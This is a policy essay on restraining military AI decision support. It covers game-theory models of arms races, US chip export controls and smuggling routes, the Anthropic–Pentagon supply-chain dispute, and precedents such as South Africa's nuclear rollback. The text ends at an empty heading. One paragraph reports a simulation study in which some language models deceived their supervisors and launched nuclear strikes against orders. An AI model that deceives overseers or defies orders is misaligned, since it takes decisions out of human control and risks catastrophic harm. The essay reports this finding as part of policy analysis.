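Some theorists think the stag hunt is a better model than the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and leaves for a hare only out of fear that the other will leave first. If military AI is like this, a state's best outcome is for both sides to hold back, and it adopts the systems only because it expects its rival to.

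Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this case for superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that a race to build it could provoke a preventive attack, end in a loss of control, or destroy the winner's own democracy. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and a mutual race a payoff of 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the order clear.)

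Trust then decides the outcome. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It should hold back too if:

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

Swapping two of the earlier payoffs, so that R = 5 and T = 3, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Restraint is then at least as good as adoption if 5p ≥ 3p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3, where p is the probability that the rival also holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a probability of 1/9 is enough. But if holding back alone means losing a war, and S falls to −10, the state needs to be about 85 percent sure that its rival will hold back. A government that prefers mutual restraint can therefore still adopt the systems because it fears its rival will.

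Katzke and Futerman do not extend their conclusion to military AI in general, and they write that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed because civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. Each use of decision support therefore needs its own analysis. Conventional targeting looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since the United States presumably preferred having Maven when Iran had nothing like it. Nuclear warning may be closer to a stag hunt. If an AI system makes a false alarm more likely to end in a launch, a state gains little from being the only one to use it, because its own cities would be among the targets of retaliation. *GT-HarmBench* likewise treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, though it treats autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma.

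### When errors hurt the side that makes them

A state may also hold back without trusting anyone, because its own system might fail. If the expected loss from failure is c, the state's original payoffs from adopting fall to 5 − c when it adopts alone and 1 − c when its rival adopts too.

| Expected cost of failure | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
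| Below 1 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Between 1 and 2 | Adopt | Hold back |
| Above 2 | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, each state wants to be the only adopter, so the game becomes a contest over who gives way. In the last row, a self-interested state would not adopt the software anyway, so no agreement is needed.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for superintelligence. It models two states that each choose whether to pause or race, treating a pause as completely safe and racing as carrying a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, but both race if they fear the rival's lead more. Both are most likely to race when they are almost level. Between these cases, the result may be a stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. A pause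 is easier when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is doubt about whether anyone can build the technology at all.

For decision support, much depends on whom the errors harm. The strike on the school in Minab killed Iranian children and did not stop the American campaign. A targeting system can make terrible mistakes while c stays below 1 for the state that uses it. That state has a much stronger selfish reason for caution when errors hurt its own side, for example when software marks friendly troops as enemies or wastes a scarce missile on a decoy. The false report about the Chinese ship is another example, because it nearly sent American forces into an armed confrontation with a nuclear power.

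Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, emphasise the danger of escalation. They cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which 12 language models made simulated high-stakes decisions. Some models deceived their supervisors, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer. Like Payne's games, these simulations gave the models far more authority than a staff tool has.

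Governments must also believe in the risk before it can restrain them. Hegseth judged that moving slowly was worse than using AI systems that might be poorly aligned, a risk he did not deny. A minister who shared his estimate would put c below 1 and adopt the systems. Only better evidence about how often these systems fail could show whether that estimate is wrong.

### Small and short-lived leads

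The case for adopting whatever other states adopt is weaker if the systems give only a small advantage, and the evidence from Iran leaves the size of that advantage uncertain. In the repeated game, lowering T, the payoff from cheating, from 5 to 3.5 reduces the right-hand side of the condition from 0.5 to 0.2. Even if cheating stays hidden for four rounds, the minimum δ needed to sustain restraint falls from about 0.84 to about 0.67.

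A short lead has a similar effect. Suppose a cheater could stay hidden for four rounds, but its rival gets equally good software after one round for unrelated reasons. The cheater then keeps its advantage for only one round, and the minimum δ falls back to 0.5. Fast diffusion therefore makes restraint easier by shortening leads, but harder by adding competitors.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies similar reasoning to the most advanced AI models. He thinks Washington and Beijing could accept limited monitoring of each other's training runs if neither expected a lead to last. If the country ahead believed its lead would be permanent, it would have no reason to give its rival any warning.

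Whether a lead is short depends on what a state plans to do with it. A few months, the usual lag of open-weight models, is long enough for a large campaign, since American forces struck thousands of targets in Iran within six weeks. A state planning a surprise attack might need an advantage for only one night. Leads in organisation also last much longer than leads in models, and a government may value such a lead enough to refuse any limit on using it.

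### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a stag hunt, each side's expectations about the other can determine whether both hold back. Take the version in which a state holds back if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Suppose each state puts that chance at 40%, then hears the other's defence minister announce a race. If both estimates fall to 30%, both states adopt the systems, although neither has changed its aims or its technology. Each then sees the other adopting and concludes that it was right to worry. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference, because both states would adopt anyway.

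Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of technology, warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. Hegseth's strategy uses the phrase "AI arms race" and promises dominance, so a Chinese planner could reasonably read it as a sign that the United States will not hold back.

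The Cold War is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and a large Soviet build-up followed. False fears were one cause, but the armed services also wanted the missiles, and Moscow had just lost face over Cuba.

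Rhetoric probably explains little of the adoption so far, since Russia and China started their programmes long before Hegseth's strategy and for their own reasons. It may matter more for restraint that states still practise, such as keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, because a government has good reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

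## Whether the technology can be withheld

A government that does not trust its rivals to hold back can try to deny them the technology instead. No single supplier controls every part of a decision-support system, so the government has to choose which parts to withhold.

| Part | Who controls it | How a barred state gets round the control | What the control delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly the US government | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, domestic chips | Training the best models |
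| Closed models | The developer and its government | False accounts, copying the model's answers | Use of the newest model, by months |
| Open-weight models | The developer, until release | Downloading the model | Nothing after release |
| Integration software | Defence firms and their governments | Building its own | A working system, by years |
| Satellite imagery | Satellite companies and their governments | Buying from another country | Finding targets and checking strikes |
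| Combat data | Armies that have fought recently | Its own war, theft, footage on the internet | Reliable recognition of a particular enemy's equipment |

### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because their makers use American technology. An exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send such chips to about 45 countries, or to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China or another restricted state. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other restricted states.

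China can still buy some American chips legally. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that the ban covers Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell family, while BIS considers sales of the H200 case by case. Since January 2026 an exporter of H200s has had to show that American customers will not lose out, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

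Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent banned chips in a country such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to end this. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), it requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that gives companies from restricted states access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

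If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips already abroad. Operators that already rent out this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

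The rule covers only data centres abroad, so a Chinese firm can still rent chips in Virginia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. BIS has also not said how it will judge applications.

Enforcement is a bigger doubt. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which suggests that the Commerce Department was not its main proponent. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the official who oversees BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why Commerce did not act on a classified warning in May about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

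### Why running a model needs so little hardware

To train a language model, a developer adjusts its parameters over trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running the finished model leaves the parameters fixed and uses them once for each token it reads or writes. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is:

Training: 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Running: 2 × parameters × tokens read or written

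Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 750 of them would need almost a year. The largest models take many times more operations.

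Reading takes much less computation. If each of the 6 million pages that Maven reportedly processes in a day has 600 tokens, this model would need 2 × 10¹¹ × 3.6 × 10⁹ = 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations to read them all, which about 21 H100s could perform in a day. The chips must also hold the model in memory, but a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each.

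A limit of about 750 chips would therefore delay a developer for a long time, but the same number would let an army read Maven's daily intake about 36 times over. Real systems are less efficient, and software that reread every page 100 times to check its conclusions would need 2,100 chips. So chip controls could restrict very heavy use of language models, but they can hardly prevent ordinary use or stop the vision models on drones, which need much smaller computers.

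The controls can still affect armies indirectly. If Chinese developers have fewer chips for training, they will probably release good open-weight models later, so Russia and Iran will have to wait longer to download them.

### How chips reach barred users

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the American research group C4ADS, identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China: purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and companies with hidden owners. One importer with hidden owners handled $4.6 billion worth of these chips.

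The university purchases are tiny by comparison. C4ADS traced 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and some of the buyers reportedly have ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors. If all 56 were H100s, they would provide more than twice the computing power needed for the reading in the Maven example. Because such orders are so small, an enforcement agency could stop 99 percent of smuggling by value and still miss one from a military laboratory.

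Trade records suggest a much larger flow of smuggled chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but customs totals cannot show what the shipments contained or who received them.

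Renting computing power may matter more for training. ChinaTalk estimates that foreign data centres supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for the most advanced models, equal to some 1.2 million H100s. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers built their latest models on Blackwell chips. If DePue is right, the PLA can benefit from banned chips without importing any, because its contractors can build on DeepSeek's models.

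Russia gets Western hardware through intermediaries and pays more for it. Iran relied on foreign services for its best-documented uses of AI in the war, so chip controls hardly affected those uses. There is little public evidence that any of the three has abandoned a decision-support project for lack of chips, although outsiders would probably not hear about it if one had.

### Models, software and data

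A company that offers a closed model as a service can cut off a user, but only after it notices the misuse. Anthropic banned the user who compiled Iran's naval handbooks after Claude had already helped with them.

A rival developer can also query a closed model many thousands of times and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead (cited in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The estimate depends on how much additional compute improves models, which is uncertain. China rejects the accusation that its developers distil American models maliciously.

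Developers also have to protect the file containing the model's weights from theft. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026).

No one can recall an open-weight model after its release. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it, including the control on weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

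Singh reports that Chinese developers now fear American restrictions on their open-weight models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centres full of American chips help Chinese models spread abroad, so such restrictions could matter commercially. But the restrictions would not remove a copy from a Russian army server, and only the developers and Beijing can stop future releases.

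Integration software is easier to withhold because it needs constant work by people who understand it. Russia spent about two decades trying to connect its own command systems. But Russia and China were never likely to buy Maven, so the power to refuse it gives leverage mainly over friendly states. Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven on 27 November, worth about $300 million. Its defence minister said Poland would hold "all the tools and all the keys in our hands". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* argues that having servers in Poland does not determine who updates the software or what happens if Poland wants to leave.

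Controls on satellite imagery restrict buyers only as much as the least cooperative seller does, and in the Iran war that seller was reportedly China's MizarVision. Ukraine has firmer control of its combat data, but Russia collects similar data by filming the same war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the cases so far, governments wanted to keep technology from others, but in 2026 Anthropic tried to limit how its own government could use it.

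Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered software that recommends targets to an officer, and Claude was already part of Maven.

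The talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it, but said it would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* recounts. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and the Pentagon used Claude in the war.

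Hegseth issued the formal designation in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim".

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law in this case covers "any person". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could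 not alter the model after delivery.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

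Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the second designation remained in force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

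Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful uses. His objection has a reasonable democratic basis, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. This argument justifies ending the contract more easily than barring other contractors from using Claude. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

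The dispute suggests that a supplier mostly cannot restrain its government. Anthropic kept its limits, but the military continued to use Claude during the war and then turned to other suppliers. The company delayed the government by at most the time needed to replace Claude with another model.

The Pentagon can accept some limits, however. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms sound close to Anthropic's, but OpenAI's summary doesn't show who decides whether an operation breaks them, which may be the important difference. If every leading developer insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would find them harder to avoid, but it could still run an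 open-weight model with no supplier to object.

Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have had to give in.

### Buying time or speeding up substitutes

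Supporters of denial hope it will lengthen the American lead, even if only for a time, so that the United States can slow down, test its systems or negotiate without fear that China will overtake it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China could not keep up as well as it does without American help. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of a company using part of that lead for safety.

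The Institute for Progress expects China's AI computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips and the remaining 3.1 million or so from other chips. Rented foreign computing would supply 2.8 million of the total. If the November rule cut off all the rented computing, China would have to nearly double the 3.1 million expected from other chips within the year to make up the loss.

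In the short run, an enforced ban on chip exports to China would almost certainly deprive China of more computing power than it would prompt China to add. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia ships, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory.

The long-run effect of American controls is harder to judge. Huawei now plans to release its next training chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and Beijing discourages purchases of American chips. The controls may not have caused either, since China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips before 2022. Europe offers clearer evidence that states develop substitutes when they fear being denied a technology. France and Germany want their own targeting platforms, although nobody has refused to sell them Maven.

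Controls can also annoy states whose support Washington needs. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American-owned data centre in Malaysia may be exempt if its supplier files reports. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the new "authorized" status. Such states have few alternatives while Huawei's output is so small, but this treatment may make them more willing to buy from Huawei when its output grows.

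Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two American strategies, deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and presents a middle path as more likely. A middle path could well combine the disadvantages of both. China would have a strong incentive to build its own chips, and legal sales, smuggling and unenforced rules would keep its developers supplied in the meantime.

Even strict enforcement would give negotiators little time. ChinaTalk puts the gain from the November rule at six months, whereas the first American-Soviet agreements to limit strategic arms took two and a half years to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972. Beijing might also see any limit proposed during that time as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, unless Washington offered to relax the controls in return.

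## Whether adopted systems can be given up

Export controls can delay a state from acquiring its first decision-support system, but they do not remove the systems that headquarters already use. That would take rollback, in which a state gives up a military capability or lastingly reduces it. States have rolled back nuclear weapons, poison gas, missiles and battleships. With software, it is harder for a state to convince others that it has given up the capability, because it could reinstall a deleted program within a day.

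### Four kinds of reversal

A government could destroy its system, keep it without using it, bar it from certain roles, or stop expanding it. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Kind of reversal | Precedent | What it would mean for decision support | Time needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the capability | South Africa's nuclear weapons | Deleting the software, models and data, and disbanding the teams | Days for an open-weight model, years for the teams and data links |
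| Keeping it unused | Poison gas in most of the Second World War | Planning strikes by hand with the platform switched off | Hours, if engineers maintain it |
| Barring it from certain roles | Lasers designed to blind | Using it for supply planning but not for nuclear warning | Hours, with new orders or settings |
| Freezing its growth | Battleships after 1922 | Capping the number of users, headquarters or chips | Days for user accounts, months for chips |

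Destroying the model itself achieves less than dismantling the rest of the system. Even a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a state could not prove that nobody had kept a copy. It could also download an open-weight model again. The rest of the system would take longer to restore. If a state also cut the data feeds and reassigned the engineers, it might need years to rebuild something like Maven.

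A government that promises to leave a system unused gives up little, since it can restart the system when war seems near. For the same reason, the promise would hardly reassure a rival. The rival might take some comfort if the government also stopped maintaining the system, because its data connections would then fail.

Barring a system from certain roles avoids the problem of hidden copies, because the state may keep the software and promises only to limit how its headquarters use it. However, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that once inspectors left, a state could change its software far more easily than it could build new missiles.

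A freeze would have to limit something that can be counted. A cap on users would be simple to specify, but a better model could let the same users process many more targets. A cap on chips would still allow most ordinary use, as export controls do.

### What makes adoption hard to undo

The hardest thing to recover after giving up a system may be the staff who can do the work by hand. In an invented example, a headquarters has 300 officers who can build a target list without the software. A third of them change posts each year, and the headquarters trains their replacements only on the software. About 89 of the original 300 remain after three years and about 40 after five. Many armed forces do move their officers every two or three years. Regular exercises with the software switched off would preserve some of the skill.

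Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs. Armed forces would then cope worse if the software failed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also predict that automation will reduce the staff needed for the air tasking cycle. For ammunition resupply, they suggest moving the spare people to other military work.

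It is unclear how many posts American headquarters have cut because of Maven. The 20-person cell worked in exercises, so it isn't evidence that the Army has dismissed the other 1,980 people. Hegseth's policy, not software, led to the clearest known cut, which reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. That cut still shows how quickly a headquarters can lose people whose work a later commander may want.

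The data connections are also hard to replace. If the Pentagon has shut down the older systems that Maven replaced, a commander who switched off Maven would have nothing to go back to. Similarly, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave open whether a new AI tool should connect to the program that now produces the Air Force's daily flying orders or eventually replace it. Keeping that program would make it much easier to give up the AI tool, but the Air Force would have to pay every year for a backup it might never use.

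One fast system can also create a need for another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that artillery units that strike targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. If an army automated both targeting and resupply and later gave up only the supply software, its guns could run out of ammunition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also argue that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the armed force changes who decides and who checks. If they are right, an army has to reorganise to get the full benefit, and this reorganisation makes the system hard to give up.

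The Pentagon's contracts now commit it to AI models in general more than to any one supplier. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it easier to replace one company's model with another's, but more companies would lose business if the Pentagon used fewer models.

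The Pentagon probably depends on some AI systems more than others. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They expect adoption to stay within a handful of offices unless the Pentagon builds up its staff, policies and infrastructure. Maven has already spread further than that, but newer tools may well remain limited to a few offices. An office that has only tried out a language model can still easily stop using it.

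Fear of rivals discourages states from withdrawing systems even where withdrawal would be easy. Hegseth assumes a race in his strategy, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also called for reliable, controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it made no office responsible for this and provided no money for it. It's therefore unclear who would recommend withdrawing a system that kept failing.

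### What happens after serious errors

In the known cases, the United States has responded to errors by repairing the systems. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir reportedly added checks to Maven, and the Pentagon later extended the system to more users. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude followed a contract dispute, not a mistake by the model. It is unclear whether any armed force has withdrawn or restricted a decision-support system because of its errors, partly because a headquarters could do so in secret.

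The Patriot air defence system suggests how a military might restrict a system it keeps. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later recommended giving operators more control over the batteries. The Army kept the Patriot because it needed it against missiles. The case for restriction was strong because the errors killed the coalition's own airmen and investigators could tell which battery had fired. When a headquarters using decision-support software strikes the wrong building, it may take months to find out whether the software contributed.

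Users may also stop using a system without being ordered to. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, and then bypass it. This would be the easiest form of reversal, but it is unreliable because officers with little time may instead trust the model too much, as some of Central Command's staff reportedly did with Maven.

### When states accept limits on weapons

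Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to control weapons from the crossbow to the cluster bomb. They conclude that success depends on whether states want control and whether it is feasible. States want control when a weapon seems horrible, indiscriminate or destabilising relative to its military value, which usually matters most. Control is feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can obey it in practice, states can see whether others comply, and few states have to agree. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful if it restrained states, even if some cheated or it eventually collapsed.

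Decision support does badly on most of these tests. Armed forces value it, and it causes no distinctive kind of injury. Ordinary cruise missiles killed the children in Minab, and a target list drawn up by hand could have contained the same mistake. Sean Watts, a legal scholar whose criteria Scharre and Lamberth use, found that weapons already in wide use tend to resist regulation. Many states now have or want decision-support systems, and none can easily see how another's headquarters uses them.

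Fear of retaliation in kind is also weaker with AI targeting than it was with poison gas. An army that used gas could expect its own soldiers to suffer the same injuries. But a state with slower targeting can't threaten to retaliate in kind against a faster one, and if both sides have fast targeting, each has already accepted the danger.

The framework explains the past better than it predicts the future. "Horribleness" is hard to measure in advance, and Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him. They also find that complete bans have lasted longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, which they attribute to the bans' clarity. But states may accept complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without. When Britain proposed banning submarines in 1921–22, France and others refused, saying that the problem was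 how navies used them. The submarine's value could explain both why states chose to regulate its use and why the regulation failed.

| Case | Why states wanted control | What made it feasible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's rollback, 1989–91 | The threat had faded and the weapons had become a liability | One government, uranium that inspectors could measure | Lasting |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Revulsion at poison, fear of retaliation | Clear ban, inspections | Mostly kept, with violations |
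| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles that gave little warning | Two parties, objects that inspectors could count | Ended in 2019 |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Horror at the injury, small military loss | Narrow rule about a weapon's purpose | Kept, as of 2022 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The cost of an arms race | Five parties, ships too large to hide | Lapsed in 1936 |

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

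South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had finished six and partly built a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, explains that the government had wanted a deterrent because it was isolated and faced Cuban forces in Angola, which peaked at 50,000. When the danger eased in the late 1980s, the weapons became unnecessary. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised better relations abroad.

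South Africa's rollback involved several of the four kinds of reversal. The country never used the weapons or acknowledged them to other governments. In September 1985 it limited the programme to seven devices. Stumpf regards this limit as possibly the first sign of the later change. President F. W. de Klerk ordered a study of dismantlement soon after taking office in September 1989. The enrichment plant that made the weapons' uranium closed in February 1990, and workers began taking the first device apart that July. The last uranium was returned to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991.

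Stumpf's account is detailed, but he was an official defending a policy he had carried out. Other writers suspect that the outgoing white government also did not want a black-majority government to inherit the bombs. Whatever its motives, South Africa decided alone and had no nuclear rival nearby, whereas the United States has rivals in military AI and would have to take them into account before giving it up.

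De Klerk made the programme public only in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to reconstruct its history. According to South African History Online, the destruction of records complicated this work, although officials gave inspectors thousands of pages of other documents. The agency confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994. Destroying design records makes a weapon harder to rebuild, but it can also remove evidence that the programme has ended.

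Inspectors could still check the uranium by estimating from operating records how much the plant had produced and comparing this with what they found. They can't check software this way, because making an extra copy uses up nothing they can measure. A log may show that a headquarters deleted its model, but not that an officer had already copied it.

South Africa kept the uranium after it destroyed its bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium remained in the country under IAEA inspection. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each bomb contained 50 to 60 kilograms, so the remaining uranium was enough for about six. Even the best-known case of destruction therefore relied partly on keeping a dangerous material out of weapons. The nearest equivalent for decision support would be to keep the platform and monitor how staff use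 it, although inspectors would have much less physical material to measure.

### Gas, missiles and battleships

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let states keep it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023. The slow pace had an advantage, because inspectors had years to watch the weapons being destroyed and a state that changed its mind could not have replaced them quickly.

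Gas had some military value because it forced soldiers to fight in masks that restricted their sight and breathing. For most states, the suffering it caused and the risk of retaliation outweighed that value. Scharre and Lamberth note that Bashar al-Assad used gas in Syria against people who could not retaliate with it. A ban on targeting software might fail in the same way when an opponent cannot respond with similar software. In 2026, for example, the United States had little reason to fear an Iranian version of Maven.

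The INF Treaty of 1987 is a better example of rivals giving up something they valued. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a computer is ranking targets or planning fuel deliveries. Research on the inner workings of AI models may eventually help, but Fujimoto and Benz think it is far from producing evidence that experts would generally accept.

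The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked for about a quarter of a century. Russia then tested a banned missile and complained that China remained free to build such weapons, and the United States withdrew in 2019. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China's growing arsenal makes two-state agreements harder to sustain, and AI decision support already has many more users than either treaty had parties.

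The Washington Naval Treaty was a partly successful freeze. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers, with the British, American and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. They had no inspectors, but violations would have been hard to hide because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could see. The limits saved money and lasted 14 years. But navies competed in cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until 1930. Japan also resented its smaller share and eventually let the agreements lapse.

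A cap on military AI would probably redirect competition in the same way. If states limited the chips in each headquarters, developers would work harder on models that needed fewer. The naval powers could roughly compare their fleets by tonnage, but states would find it much harder to judge how many Maven licences are equivalent to one well-trained Chinese headquarters.

### The closest precedent

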